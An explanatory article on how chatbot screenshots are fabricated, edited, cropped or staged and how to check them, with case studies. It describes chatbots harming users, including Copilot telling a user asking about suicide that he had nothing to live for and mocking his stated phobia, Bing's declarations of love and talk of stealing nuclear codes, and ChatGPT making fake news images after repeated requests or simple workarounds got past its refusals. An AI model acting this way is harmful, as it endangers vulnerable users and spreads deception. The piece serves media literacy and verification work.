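# Fake, edited and cropped chatbot screenshots and how to authenticate them

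## What a chatbot screenshot shows and what it leaves out

A chatbot screenshot is an image of a conversation between a person and an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People post these images to show that a chatbot threatened somebody, gave dangerous advice or made an absurd mistake. Some show answers that no chatbot gave. Others accurately copy the screen but mislead because the answer depended on something the image doesn't show.

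*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for cryptographically signed conversation records, argues that current platforms give outsiders no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in which conversational context, and when. A screenshot is weak evidence of all three because of how a chatbot arrives at an answer.

### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model's context is everything it received before it answered, and the question shown in a screenshot is often a small part of that. The model answers using only this context and what it learned in training.

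The context usually begins with instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. These instructions, called the system prompt, steer the tone, level of detail and style of the responses, according to OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for people who build on its models. Users do not see the system prompt in the chat window, and the company can change it from one day to the next.

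Custom instructions are directions that a user gives a chatbot once and that the software then applies to every conversation, often without displaying them there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* sets the limit at 1,500 characters on the two cheapest plans (Free and Go) and 5,000 on the others, enough for a detailed character sketch. On the same page, OpenAI contradicts itself about when changes take effect, saying first that they apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, and later that they affect only future conversations. If changes do apply to existing chats, a user can change the instructions halfway through a conversation, and a single screenshot can then show replies written under different instructions. The French company Mistral AI says in *Set custom instructions* that new instructions for its assistant Work don't affect existing tasks. ChatGPT also has projects,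 which are folders of related chats with their own instructions. OpenAI says these override the user's general ones.

A menu setting can also change a chatbot's tone without the user writing anything. ChatGPT offers seven personalities, and OpenAI publishes sample answers to the same prompt under each. When a user asks for quick advice before a big presentation, ChatGPT recommends a slow, deep breath under the default personality. Under Cynical, it replies that "nobody cares about your slides as much as you think they do." In a screenshot posted without the setting, that line would look as if the chatbot had become hostile to its user. Selecting a new personality also affects existing conversations.

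A screenshot also leaves out memory, the information a chatbot carries from one conversation into another. Since April 2025, ChatGPT's memory has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as a list of saved facts, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. It can also draw on files and connected apps, such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The system selects what seems relevant to each response, so even an honest user may not know what information it used. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so something typed months ago in a deleted chat can still affect today's answer. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can ignore memories and custom instructions, but only if the user chooses the unpersonalized option before the conversation starts. Anthropic's Claude also has memory and "incognito"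 chats.

Earlier messages in the same conversation are part of the context and can affect later answers. If the user's first message asked for the voice of a pirate, the tenth answer may still be in that voice. The context also includes uploaded files and web pages that the software retrieves while composing an answer. ChatGPT may use remembered details to phrase a web search, according to OpenAI, so two people who type the same question can get answers drawn from different pages. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above some search results, also draw on retrieved pages, though there may be no conversation at all.

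All this text goes to a particular model, which can be hard to identify. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying subscribers began moving to a model called GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, with a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, to follow for Free and Go users a day later. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna for those two plans. The menu label is only "GPT-6", and at the highest effort setting, Pro, it refers to a different model, Astra. When a user reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT may switch to another model. OpenAI can also change a model's behaviour without renaming it, as it did in May 2026 when it altered the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Old conversations can carry over to newer models, according to OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, so one long thread may contain replies from several models.

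Even if somebody held all of this fixed, the answer could still differ from one run to the next, because chatbots normally choose their words partly by chance, through a process called sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

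One random draw can change a chatbot's whole reply. Suppose a user asks "Can I switch you off?", and the model gives "Yes" a 97 per cent probability as the first word and "No" 3 per cent. About three runs in a hundred will begin with "No", and the rest of the reply will then tend to fit that refusal, because the model builds on the words already there. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so halving the temperature squares the odds between any two words, and doubling it takes their square root. Here the odds of "Yes" against "No" are about 32 to 1. At half the temperature, "No" comes up roughly once in a thousand runs, and at double the temperature, about fifteen times in a hundred. Users of consumer chatbots generally can't see or change this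 setting.

Companies that sell access to these models treat the variation as ordinary. Scholarly's *Retrying with a Different Model*, a product help page, suggests running the same prompt again on the same model because the result is sometimes better. This is a vendor's tip rather than a measurement, and working out how many tries are needed to draw a conclusion is a separate statistical problem.

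### What reaches the image

Very little of this ends up in a typical screenshot, which is one phone screen or part of a browser window:

- The answer, or as much of it as fits.
- Usually the prompt directly above it. Earlier messages appear only if the conversation was short or the person who posted it joined several images together.
- Sometimes a model name, with the imprecision just described.
- Perhaps the name of an uploaded file or a few links to retrieved pages, hardly ever what was in them.
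- For memory, at most a small "Sources" button under a ChatGPT response. OpenAI warns that the list behind it may be incomplete.
- Of the provider's instructions, the custom instructions and the temperature, nothing.

A taller screenshot shows the earlier messages but not the last item. A share link, a web address where the chatbot's provider displays a copy of a conversation, leaves out some of the same information. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's links omit custom instructions and memory sources, and a link can cover one response instead of the whole conversation.

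### One conversation, several versions

There are often several versions of the conversation behind a screenshot, so a checker can't count on finding a single true one. Xing and colleagues point out that chatbot users can rewrite earlier prompts, regenerate answers (have the chatbot answer the same prompt again), delete messages and pursue alternative branches. They conclude that this makes the notion of a "true" history ambiguous.

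Their technical description represents a conversation as a set of branches, in which each prompt with its answer is a point and each regeneration or rewritten prompt starts a new branch from an existing point. If a user sends four prompts, asks for each answer three times and continues from one of the three, the conversation contains twelve answers and nine different paths from the first prompt to the end of a branch. Each path reads like an ordinary conversation, so a reader who sees only one cannot tell that the other eight exist.

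Products handle abandoned branches differently. Since September 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to hover over a message and choose "Branch in new chat". Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) explains that this opens a new conversation with the history up to that point and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic says that editing an earlier message in Claude creates a new branch. According to Artificial Ideas, an unofficial guide, Claude and ChatGPT keep the old version accessible through a small arrow control, whereas Gemini overwrites it.

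That may already be out of date for ChatGPT. *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, says that the earlier branch is no longer accessible after an edit. In another thread, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses Once A New Message Is Sent*, the first poster reports being unable to edit a message once the next one has been sent, and a reply recommends using a mobile app that has not had its latest update. These individual complaints don't establish a general rule, but they suggest that what a user can change, and what survives the change, varies with the app and its version.

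This can mislead anyone checking a screenshot in two ways. The account holder may open the conversation and find a different answer because a later edit replaced the one in the screenshot. Or the conversation may match the screenshot, but the twenty tamer answers that came before it are on branches that nobody opened.

### Three questions

Arguments about screenshots go wrong mostly because people settle one question and believe they have settled another. There are three to keep apart:

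1. Did the chatbot produce these words?
2. What led to them?
3. How often does it happen?

Whether the chatbot produced the words in a screenshot is a historical fact that does not depend on how plausible they sound.

The words in a chatbot screenshot depend on the context, the model version and its settings, and people usually assign blame based on these causes. A threat in reply to a recipe request points to a fault in the product, but the same threat shows very little if the user asked for a threatening speech.

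Nobody can say how often the behavior in a screenshot happens without specifying the conditions. "How often does the chatbot refuse to let people switch it off?" could mean how often it does so in reply to one exact prompt on a fresh account, or across all the conversations everyone has with it. The two rates can differ greatly, and both can matter. If a chatbot answered a billion prompts a day and one answer in ten million was grotesque, users would have a hundred new, genuine examples to screenshot and post every day, even though an individual user would almost never see such an answer.

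Critics often call a screenshot fake when they discover that the user steered the chatbot, even though the chatbot did produce the words. People also often mistake proof that the words are real for proof that the chatbot usually talks that way.

### Four kinds of misleading screenshot

A fabricated screenshot shows output that the chatbot never produced. An edited screenshot shows a real exchange in which somebody changed words or interface elements, such as the model name. A cropped screenshot shows part of an exchange unaltered but leaves out text the viewer needs to understand it. A staged conversation is a real exchange steered by instructions the viewer cannot see, so that the output looks spontaneous.

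All four can produce exactly the same image. For example, the image might show the invented user's question, "Can I switch you off?", with the answer "No. I would stop you."

| Kind | What really happened | Which question the image falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated screenshot | Nobody had this exchange. Somebody typed both lines into a mock-up of the chat window. | Did the chatbot produce these words? (With no real output, the other two questions have nothing to apply to.) |
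| Edited screenshot | The chatbot answered "Yes. I would not stop you." Somebody changed "Yes" to "No" and removed "not". | Did the chatbot produce these words? |
| Cropped screenshot | The user had first asked the chatbot to play the villain in a school play. The image begins below that request. | What led to them? And, by implication, how often does it happen to people who ask only this? |
| Staged conversation | The user's custom instructions tell the chatbot to answer any question about switching it off like a film villain. The conversation itself consists of the two visible lines. | What led to them? And, by implication, how often does it happen to people who ask only this? |

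Cropped screenshots and staged conversations do the same harm, but a checker has to handle them differently. Scrolling up in the conversation reveals what was cropped out, but it doesn't expose staging, because the screenshot already shows the whole visible conversation and whatever steered the chatbot is in a settings menu or in memory.

These categories can overlap. An edit can change only the prompt, so that the chatbot's answer is real but the image misrepresents what led to it. One image can also combine methods, such as a staged conversation with its first message cropped out. Screenshots can also mislead without anyone intending it. Phone screens are short, so plenty of cropping is innocent, and a person who chose the Cynical personality in spring and forgot about it can post an answer in autumn that misleads viewers just as a staged one would.

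No kind in the table has frequency as its main target, because a person can mislead people about how often a chatbot gives an answer without manipulating the image. A user can ask "Can I switch you off?" on a fresh account with no instructions, regenerate the answer forty times, get "No. I would stop you." once, and post the entire conversation as it then appears on the screen. The chatbot did write those words, and nothing steered it toward them, but viewers don't see the other forty answers.

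## How fabricated and edited screenshots are made

A chatbot's model generates an answer, the company's server stores it and sends it to the user's device, the browser or app displays it, and a screenshot copies whatever is on the screen. A forger can change the page before taking the screenshot, edit the image afterwards, or produce the whole picture without using the chatbot. The method determines what evidence survives for a checker, and one of the easiest methods leaves nothing in the image for a forensic tool to find.

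### Text changed in the browser

Desktop browsers include developer tools, a panel that programmers use to find faults in web pages. Anyone can also use the panel to change how a loaded page appears on their own screen, including the words of a chatbot's answer. A screenshot taken after the change is edited, or fabricated if the person replaced the whole exchange.

The false text looks right because the browser draws words entered by the person at the keyboard the same way it draws words from the server. The server sends text and code, and the browser keeps a working copy of the page in memory as a set of elements, such as paragraphs and buttons. For each element, it looks up the font, size, colour and width that the site's designers chose, calculates where the lines break, and paints the pixels. When an element changes, the browser repeats the calculation and paints again. Chatbot sites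 rely on this to show an answer a few words at a time.

A person can edit a chatbot's answer in the browser, for example by changing "Yes. I would not stop you." to "No. I would stop you." The browser displays the new sentence in the site's own font and size. The words after the deleted "not" move left, any later lines wrap again to fit the column, and the buttons underneath move up if the answer has become shorter. The person then takes an ordinary screenshot. The image file is unaltered and accurately shows what was on the screen, but the text on the screen was false.

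Forensic tools mostly look for a part of an image whose history differs from the rest. A face pasted into a photograph, for example, may have different grain, sharpness or compression from its surroundings. A screenshot of an edited web page has no pasted-in part, because the same browser rendered the false words and the true ones with the same code before the screenshot was taken.

Suppose one user receives the answer "No. I would stop you." and another receives "Yes. I would not stop you." and edits the page to show the first answer. If they have the same browser, screen and settings, their screenshots can be identical down to the last pixel, and no analysis of the pixels can then tell which is real, however good the tool. A clean forensic result is therefore no reason to rule out a page edit.

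The content can still reveal an edit if the forger overlooks text that no longer fits. ChatGPT's sidebar lists conversations under short titles generated from their contents, and the title may still match the original exchange. A later reply may respond to a sentence that is no longer there. If the forger changed only the first line of a long answer, the rest may contradict it. A careful forger will fix these inconsistencies or keep them out of the screenshot. A phone-shaped screenshot could also have been made this way, because developer tools can display a page at a phone's dimensions.

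An edit made in the browser's developer tools changes only that browser's copy of the page. It sends nothing to the server, so the company's record stays the same. Reloading the page fetches the conversation from the server again and restores the original words. The edit button that chatbots offer for prompts is different because it sends the new wording to the server.

The best check is to view the conversation somewhere other than the screen shown in the screenshot. The account holder can open it on a second device or create a share link, and the provider can check its logs. If the words appear there, the chatbot produced them, and nobody added them with developer tools. If they don't, an edit is more likely, though the user may have regenerated the answer or rewritten the prompt since taking the screenshot. A missing conversation is weaker evidence, because people delete chats for many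 reasons. Watching the page reload on the poster's own computer is also less reliable, because a browser add-on can repeat the edit every time the page loads.

Screenshots of Google's AI Overviews are harder to authenticate. Someone can use developer tools to edit a results page just as easily as a chatbot conversation, but the user may have no stored conversation to reopen, and a second search may produce a different summary or none at all.

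People who check social media posts face the same kind of forgery but have more evidence to check it against. Farris and Nelson (2024), in *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, say that fake posts made with developer tools or generator sites are indistinguishable from screenshots of real posts. This is their assessment, not an experimental result, and it doesn't cover chatbots. They look for the original post through search engines, fact-checking sites and web archives. They also describe a system by Parikh and colleagues that extracted the name, text and time from a screenshot and compared them with Twitter's database. It was 83 per cent accurate, using a collection of 100 screenshots. It could not judge a post that was no longer online, and it depended on public access to Twitter's data, which ended in February 2023.

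Chatbot companies do not run public databases of their users' conversations, for privacy reasons. A typical chatbot screenshot also lacks the username and date that Farris and Nelson's software reads from an image to help find the original. A checker who wants to see the record of a conversation has to get it from the person who posted the image or from the company, and either may have reasons not to help.

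### Fake-chat generators

A fake-chat generator is a website that puts whatever text a visitor enters into an imitation chat window. Some of these sites imitate chatbots. Farris and Nelson name two similar sites for social media posts, TweetGen and GenerateStatus, and illustrate TweetGen with a fake tweet about pineapple on pizza. Their paper also reproduces a fake post attributed to the investor Warren Buffett, which a Twitter user shared as a joke. A joke image can become a false claim when somebody reposts it without the caption.

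These sites produce fabricated screenshots. The forger chooses everything the template allows, perhaps including the model name and the time. These images also contain no splice for forensic tools to detect, because the site draws the frame and the text together.

Whoever runs a generator has to copy the fonts, spacing, icons and buttons of the real product, and update the template whenever the company changes them. A checker can look for mistakes by comparing the image with the product as it looked at the time. The template may include a button that the company had already removed, or break lines at the wrong width. Chatbots also mark bold type and headings with symbols such as asterisks, which the real site converts into formatting, and a crude template may leave the symbols visible.

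Some mismatches are stronger evidence of a fake than others. A model name that the company had not yet announced when the image first appeared online is strong evidence, barring a leak or a private test. A difference in layout is much weaker evidence, because companies try different designs on different users, and an app's appearance also varies with its version, the phone, the language and the text size.

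A perfect match with the chatbot's interface is almost no evidence that a screenshot is authentic, because a well-maintained generator template or a page edited in the browser will also match. Asking the poster to open the conversation is more useful. Someone who used a generator has no conversation to open, but neither does an honest person who deleted the chat.

### Changes to the captured image

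A forger can use an image editor to change words or interface elements in a finished screenshot while leaving every other pixel as it was. Forensic tools have the best chance of detecting this kind of forgery because the edited parts of the image were produced differently from the rest.

To turn "Yes. I would not stop you." into "No. I would stop you." in an image editor, the forger has to cover "Yes", write "No" in a matching typeface, remove "not" and close the gap. The new letters may be slightly too heavy or sit a pixel too low. Their edges can also differ, because screens smooth the curves of letters with partly shaded pixels, and an image editor may calculate that shading differently from a browser. The patch over the old word may also differ from the background colour, but too slightly to notice without raising the contrast.

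Line breaks can reveal some edits, and checking them takes no software. A browser normally fits as many words as it can on a line before starting the next. If a line ends early even though the next word would clearly have fit, someone may have shortened the text after the browser drew it. A deliberate line break in the answer can look the same, so an early break is a reason to ask for the conversation, not proof of an edit. This check doesn't catch text changed in developer tools, because the browser wraps it again.

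Screenshots are easier to alter cleanly than photographs. The background is often a single flat colour with no grain or shadows, and a forger can copy genuine letters from elsewhere in the same image. The forger may be able to remove the last sentence of an answer just by covering it with the background colour. Social media platforms then often shrink and recompress uploaded images, which destroys small differences and can create new ones around the edges of letters.

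A checker should examine the earliest copy available and look closely at any oddities in it, because those in a much-reposted version may only be the result of compression. If an earlier copy has different words, comparing the two shows where someone changed the text, but the checker still has to work out which version came from the chatbot.

### Screenshots from image-generation models

An image-generation model produces a picture from a written description. It generates the letters as part of the picture, just as it would a tree or a face, so it needs no web page or template. Earlier models often garbled text, which made their fake screens easy to spot. In August 2026, the German newsroom CORRECTIV published a test showing how much this has changed.

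CORRECTIV asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI to make fake posts from real news outlets. Schäfer writes in *Fake News*, a report for the technology site ComputerBase, that the testers used eight false claims. These included the resignation of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a coup, a Russian declaration of war, and falsehoods about vaccines, climate change and election fraud. Most of the requests concerned Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme, because CORRECTIV had already seen fakes of it on social media. The testers also requested some posts and web-page screenshots in the style of other outlets, including Bild, Der Spiegel, the New York Times and the BBC. About three weeks later, CORRECTIV's Swiss newsroom ran a similar test with Swiss outlets.

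According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT made most of the German fakes immediately and the rest after simple workarounds, and its images were the most convincing in the test. One was a fake screenshot of an invented Tagesschau article in a Firefox window on a Mac desktop, and ChatGPT commented that this made the impression of a real screenshot even more realistic. In another run, ChatGPT generated the requested graphic even though it wrote that it could not make one that looked like a real news brand and presented a false or unsupported claim as fact.

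ChatGPT's safeguards blocked imitations of the New York Times and the BBC in the German test. They were less firm in the Swiss test, which CORRECTIV.Schweiz describes in watson's *KI-Test*. ChatGPT at first refused to make a New York Times post, but after repeated requests it produced one claiming that Russia had declared war on Switzerland. It labelled two false posts about Covid vaccines as fictional without being asked, but one of the labels was at the bottom of the image, where anyone could crop it off.

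In the German test, Gemini made fakes of the New York Times and the BBC straight away, as well as several fake Tagesschau posts and a fake screenshot of the programme's website. The quality was lower, and Notebookcheck mentions typical errors in the generated text. In the Swiss test, Gemini consistently refused. CORRECTIV.Schweiz could not find out whether Google had changed its safeguards in response to the first report.

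Copilot produced posts in the style of Tagesschau with a small "AI-Generated" label. When the Swiss testers tried it, it resisted at first but then made false posts with the logos of real outlets. The designs differed from the outlets' real posts, and the images carried the words "Made with AI".

Meta AI came closest to refusing altogether. In Germany it created only one image, which left out the false claim. In Switzerland it refused every request for a false story, but it did make an exact blank template for an Instagram post by the tabloid Blick, which a forger could easily fill in with false text.

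OpenAI told CORRECTIV that it keeps improving its safeguards and that using ChatGPT to deceive people breaks its rules, but did not explain why ChatGPT protected some outlets and not others. According to Digital Trends, Google pointed to its policies against harmful misinformation and acknowledged that generative AI works within the limits of its training. Google did not answer the Swiss newsroom. Microsoft told the Swiss testers that Copilot's protections include content filters and abuse detection systems, and that its terms of use prohibit misleading content.

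The two tests dealt with fake news, so they are only indirect evidence about fake chats. They show that an image model can put readable text into a convincing copy of a familiar screen and even add the desktop around it. The same models can probably draw a chat window, since it is simpler than a news page and often has little more than two blocks of text and a few buttons on a plain background.

The tests don't show how often that would work or which chatbots would refuse. Meta AI, for example, cited protected logos and false claims about wars and elections in its Swiss refusals. A request for a picture of a chatbot being rude to somebody might involve neither. CORRECTIV cautioned that other prompts or outlets could give different results, and Gemini's behaviour had changed within a month.

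Fake news pages are also easier to refute than fake chatbot screenshots. In late July 2026, a supposed Tagesschau report about a Russian link to the attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade spread on TikTok, X, Instagram and Facebook. CORRECTIV's fact-checkers found that it was fake and apparently made with ChatGPT. Anyone who doubts such a report can look for it on the broadcaster's website or ask the broadcaster. A chatbot company can't confirm a conversation from a screenshot alone and may need to know which account to check.

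Generated images can contain errors such as misspelt small print or slightly wrong icons. In a real screenshot, every "e" in the same style and size comes from the same font outline, so they all look alike apart from slight differences in shading. An image model generates each "e" separately, so their shapes may vary.

Such signs are becoming less useful. Becca Caddy's TechRadar article *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence* describes people uploading receipts, pregnancy tests and dating-app photographs to the Reddit forum r/isthisAI and asking strangers whether AI made them. GMK (2026), a German association for media education, describes a workshop where teachers drew up a checklist for recognising AI-generated content and then said that recognising it was no longer possible. The workshop's leader considers checklists of technical clues largely unhelpful. Detection software and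 origin marks embedded in the file can add evidence, but an image may still be fake if neither shows anything.

Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real is an unreliable way to check. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this, models that had been wrong about a fake Ryanair picture corrected themselves after the charity published its fact-check. They may have found the article. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a programming interface, which is not the typical ChatGPT experience.

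Forgers can also combine methods, such as by typing false text into a blank frame generated by an image model, so one image may have traces from more than one row of this table.

| Method | What it changes | Trace it may leave | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | The page on one person's screen; the server's record stays as it was | No splice in the pixels; perhaps a sidebar title or later reply that no longer fits | Open the conversation on another device, or see the provider's copy |
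| Fake-chat generator | Nothing real, since there was no exchange | Outdated buttons, wrong spacing, visible formatting symbols | Compare the image with the product as it looked at the time, and ask for the conversation |
| Image editor | Some pixels of a captured screenshot; the rest can stay intact | Mismatched letters, patches of background, odd line breaks, uneven compression | Find the earliest copy of the image and compare it with the conversation |
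| Image-generation model | Nothing real, since the model generates the whole picture | Misspelt small print, letters of varying shape, an AI label or origin mark | Ask for the conversation, and examine the original file for origin marks |

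## Cropped and staged conversations

A misleading screenshot often doesn't have to be forged. Anyone can ask a chatbot for an alarming sentence, then post the sentence without the request. Because the chatbot did write the words, an examiner would find nothing wrong with the image, and the words would appear even in the company's log.

Suppose a user opens a new chat and writes, "Let's play a game. Answer everything I ask with the word 'yes' and nothing else." The chatbot replies, "Yes." The user asks, "Do you listen to me when the app is closed?" The chatbot again replies, "Yes," and the chat ends there.

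The user then scrolls down until only the second question and its answer are visible, and takes a screenshot. The cropped image shows someone asking, "Do you listen to me when the app is closed?" and a chatbot answering, "Yes," which looks like a confession. In the full conversation, the answer carries no information because the chatbot would have said yes to any question.

The user could also have put the rule of the game in the custom instructions and opened a new chat. The conversation would then be staged even though there was nothing above the question to crop.

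Viewers assume they know which question an answer responds to. The "switcheroo" videos that KION describes exploit this assumption. People record a partner's reply to a harmless question, then replace the question with an embarrassing one. A screenshot with the question cropped out can mislead viewers without supplying a false question, because they guess the missing one incorrectly.

### Ways of getting the answer

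The simplest way to stage a conversation is to have the chatbot role-play. The Daily Dot reports on a viral video in which ChatGPT answers an "if you were the devil" question. Social media users had been asking it such questions for months. An answer to that question reads like a plan when the "if" is left out. Windows Central describes how Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, responding to a prompt known as SupremacyAGI, demanded worship and threatened a user with prison and a brain implant.

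If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a phrase, the user's own words appear as the chatbot's reply. A related trick is to give the chatbot a prompt designed to make it fail. The owner of one video account told The Daily Dot that ChatGPT had never correctly read out one of his letter-repeating prompts, which is the result he wants. The weakness is real, but someone who hears only the gibberish might think ChatGPT had broken down during an ordinary chat.

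Forcing a chatbot to give a one-word answer removes its hedging. Asked whether AI will destroy humanity, a model might give a qualified answer 95 per cent of the time, a flat "No" 3 per cent of the time and a flat "Yes" 2 per cent of the time. If an instruction to answer only yes or no rules out the qualified answers and the ratio of "No" to "Yes" stays the same, the share of "Yes" answers rises from 2 per cent to 40 per cent. Real models may not keep that ratio, because the instruction is part of the context and can shift it.

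Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, measured how forcing models to choose an answer affects their responses. They gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options without insisting on a choice, two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 gave only one valid answer in total. In a sample of the invalid answers from all ten models, 95 per cent stressed that the model could not express an opinion. The researchers then added demands to choose, the strongest of which claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother. With these demands, both versions of GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 still rarely did.

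Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to ask a poster for the exact prompt instead of a paraphrase.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) finds similar effects in small models. It used a story in which a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing. Asked who is bad at maths, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose "The girl" from a list of options. Without the list, it answered "Neither of them." Screenshots of the two answers would lead viewers to opposite conclusions about the model. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, researchers disagree about which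 way forced choices generally push answers.

A one-word limit doesn't always change a chatbot's answer. Tapan Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree, with and without the limit. Oak made up 94 per cent of the one-word answers and 95 per cent of those given without the limit. But when the models named a painter, the most common answer was Picasso with the limit and Van Gogh without it. The limit is probably most misleading on questions the chatbot would otherwise have hedged on or declined to answer, which are the ones people like to screenshot.

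A user can lead a current chatbot more easily by sounding unsure than by pressing for agreement. In a second study, reported in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 45 models choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat. Ending the sentence with "right?" raised agreement by up to 32 percentage points in some models and lowered it by up to 32 in others, and newer models tended to resist. Ending it with "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average.

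In a long conversation, the chatbot's earlier answers partly shape its later ones. A user who gets a slightly dark answer can ask for more detail, then for something darker, without typing a request that looks outrageous by itself. A screenshot of the twentieth answer may include only the twentieth question, which can look mild.

Standing instructions are the hardest of these methods to detect. A user can store them outside the conversation, in custom instructions, a project's settings or a saved memory, so even a live recording of the whole conversation would look spontaneous.

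Hidden steering can also come from the company. DW reported that in 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about the television company HBO. xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification", according to Dawn. A checker who saw only the HBO screenshot might reasonably, but wrongly, have suspected the user of staging it.

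### Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing

The best-known chatbot conversation of this kind took place on 14 February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He told The Ringer (2023) that he started after seeing screenshots of other people testing its limits. The Times published the roughly 10,000-word transcript and said it had removed only a few annotations with web links. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, treated the conversation as genuine when he discussed it with Roose.

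The transcript's headline quotes the line "I want to be alive." In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) explains what led to it. He had brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people repress, and asked what Bing's was like. The chatbot wrote that it didn't think it had anything to repress, then that maybe it did. Roose asked it to "tap into that feeling" and "be as unfiltered as possible." In its reply, the chatbot called what it was writing an experiment and "not the real me", and it listed its wishes, including the one in the headline, after the words "If I have a shadow self, I think it would feel like this".

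The prompt explains the dramatic form of that reply and some of its content. Roose had suggested that a shadow self might want to see images and change its rules, and the reply included both wishes, though he had taken them from the chatbot's earlier replies. Before the shadow self came up, he had asked the chatbot directly whether it wished to change any rules, and it had said no. The chatbot added the wish to be alive, which is unsurprising in a speech about a machine's forbidden desires. Roose himself thought that science fiction or his own questions might have been behind such answers.

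The remarks about nuclear codes are weaker evidence, because the transcript contains only Roose's description of them. Roose had asked for the shadow self's "ultimate fantasy", stressing that the question was hypothetical. His bracketed note says the chatbot listed making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes before a safety filter replaced the message. Fox News nevertheless opened its report by saying the chatbot wanted to steal nuclear codes, engineer a pandemic and be alive, and mentioned the shadow self only in the next paragraph.

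The declaration of love is harder to attribute to prompting. Roose writes that it came "out of nowhere", but the transcript shows some lead-up. He had just told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it. When it asked whether it could tell him a secret, he invited one, "something you've never told anyone." This lead-up explains why a confession came next, but not why the chatbot said it was in love with him.

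Roose's prompts explain even less of what followed. He tried to talk about Bing's new role in search, asked to change the topic, and then suggested films and programming languages. The chatbot returned to the subject of love each time. When he said he was married, it replied, "You're married, but you don't love your spouse." A cropped image of this part of the conversation would make the chatbot look better than the full exchange does, because it would leave out his attempts to make it stop.

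A more ordinary explanation for the final outburst is that Roose prompted it. The chatbot had given him sensible advice about buying a rake and asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He replied, "no, but i get the feeling you do," and it went back to declaring its love.

Scott told Roose that he didn't know the cause, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model, and the company capped the number of exchanges. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes an earlier complaint that points to a problem beyond Roose's questions. In November 2022, a user in India posted hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney and said it had turned rude after a comparison with a robot. Bing's chatbot later told Roose that its name was Sydney.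 Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the November replies were authentic.

Even the Times transcript lacks some of the context. The chatbot told Roose that it had operating instructions but would not show them to him.

### The Copilot dispute

A year later, Microsoft and Colin Fraser, a data scientist, publicly disagreed about who was to blame for a reply from Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot. Fraser had asked it whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then wrote, "Maybe you don't have anything to live for".

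*Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, includes both accounts. Microsoft said it had investigated this and other examples, and that the behaviour was "limited to a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted" to bypass its safety systems. The company said that people using the service as intended would not experience it, but that it had strengthened its filters. Fraser denied doing anything "particularly sneaky or tricky".

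Fraser had shared the whole conversation, so journalists could check it. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* found support for each side. Fraser did seem to be trying to confuse the chatbot at one point, when he asked more than two dozen questions in a single message. He also implied that Copilot had already called itself the Joker, although he had never asked about the character. But the conversation had gone wrong from the start. Fraser first asked Copilot not to use emojis because they gave him panic attacks. It used them in all six of its replies and once wrote that it found his phobia hilarious.

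In Bloomberg's account, Copilot's reply about ending it all finishes with a devil emoji. Gizmodo quotes another paragraph after the emoji, in which Copilot writes that it can be caring or uncaring and the user can't tell which is honest. With that paragraph included, the cruel lines read more like a performance about insincerity, though they are still appalling to send to somebody who has asked about suicide.

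A second user, who claimed on Reddit to have post-traumatic stress disorder, got similar treatment after telling Copilot that emojis would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used them anyway and wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. A reporter for Digital Trends tried the emoji prompt 20 or more times in Creative mode, an informal Microsoft setting that used a lot of emojis and so made Copilot likely to break the request. Replies turned nasty when they included an emoji, but not otherwise. The model was probably continuing its own text. Once it had broken a request with such serious stated consequences, a malicious line was a more plausible continuation than an apology.

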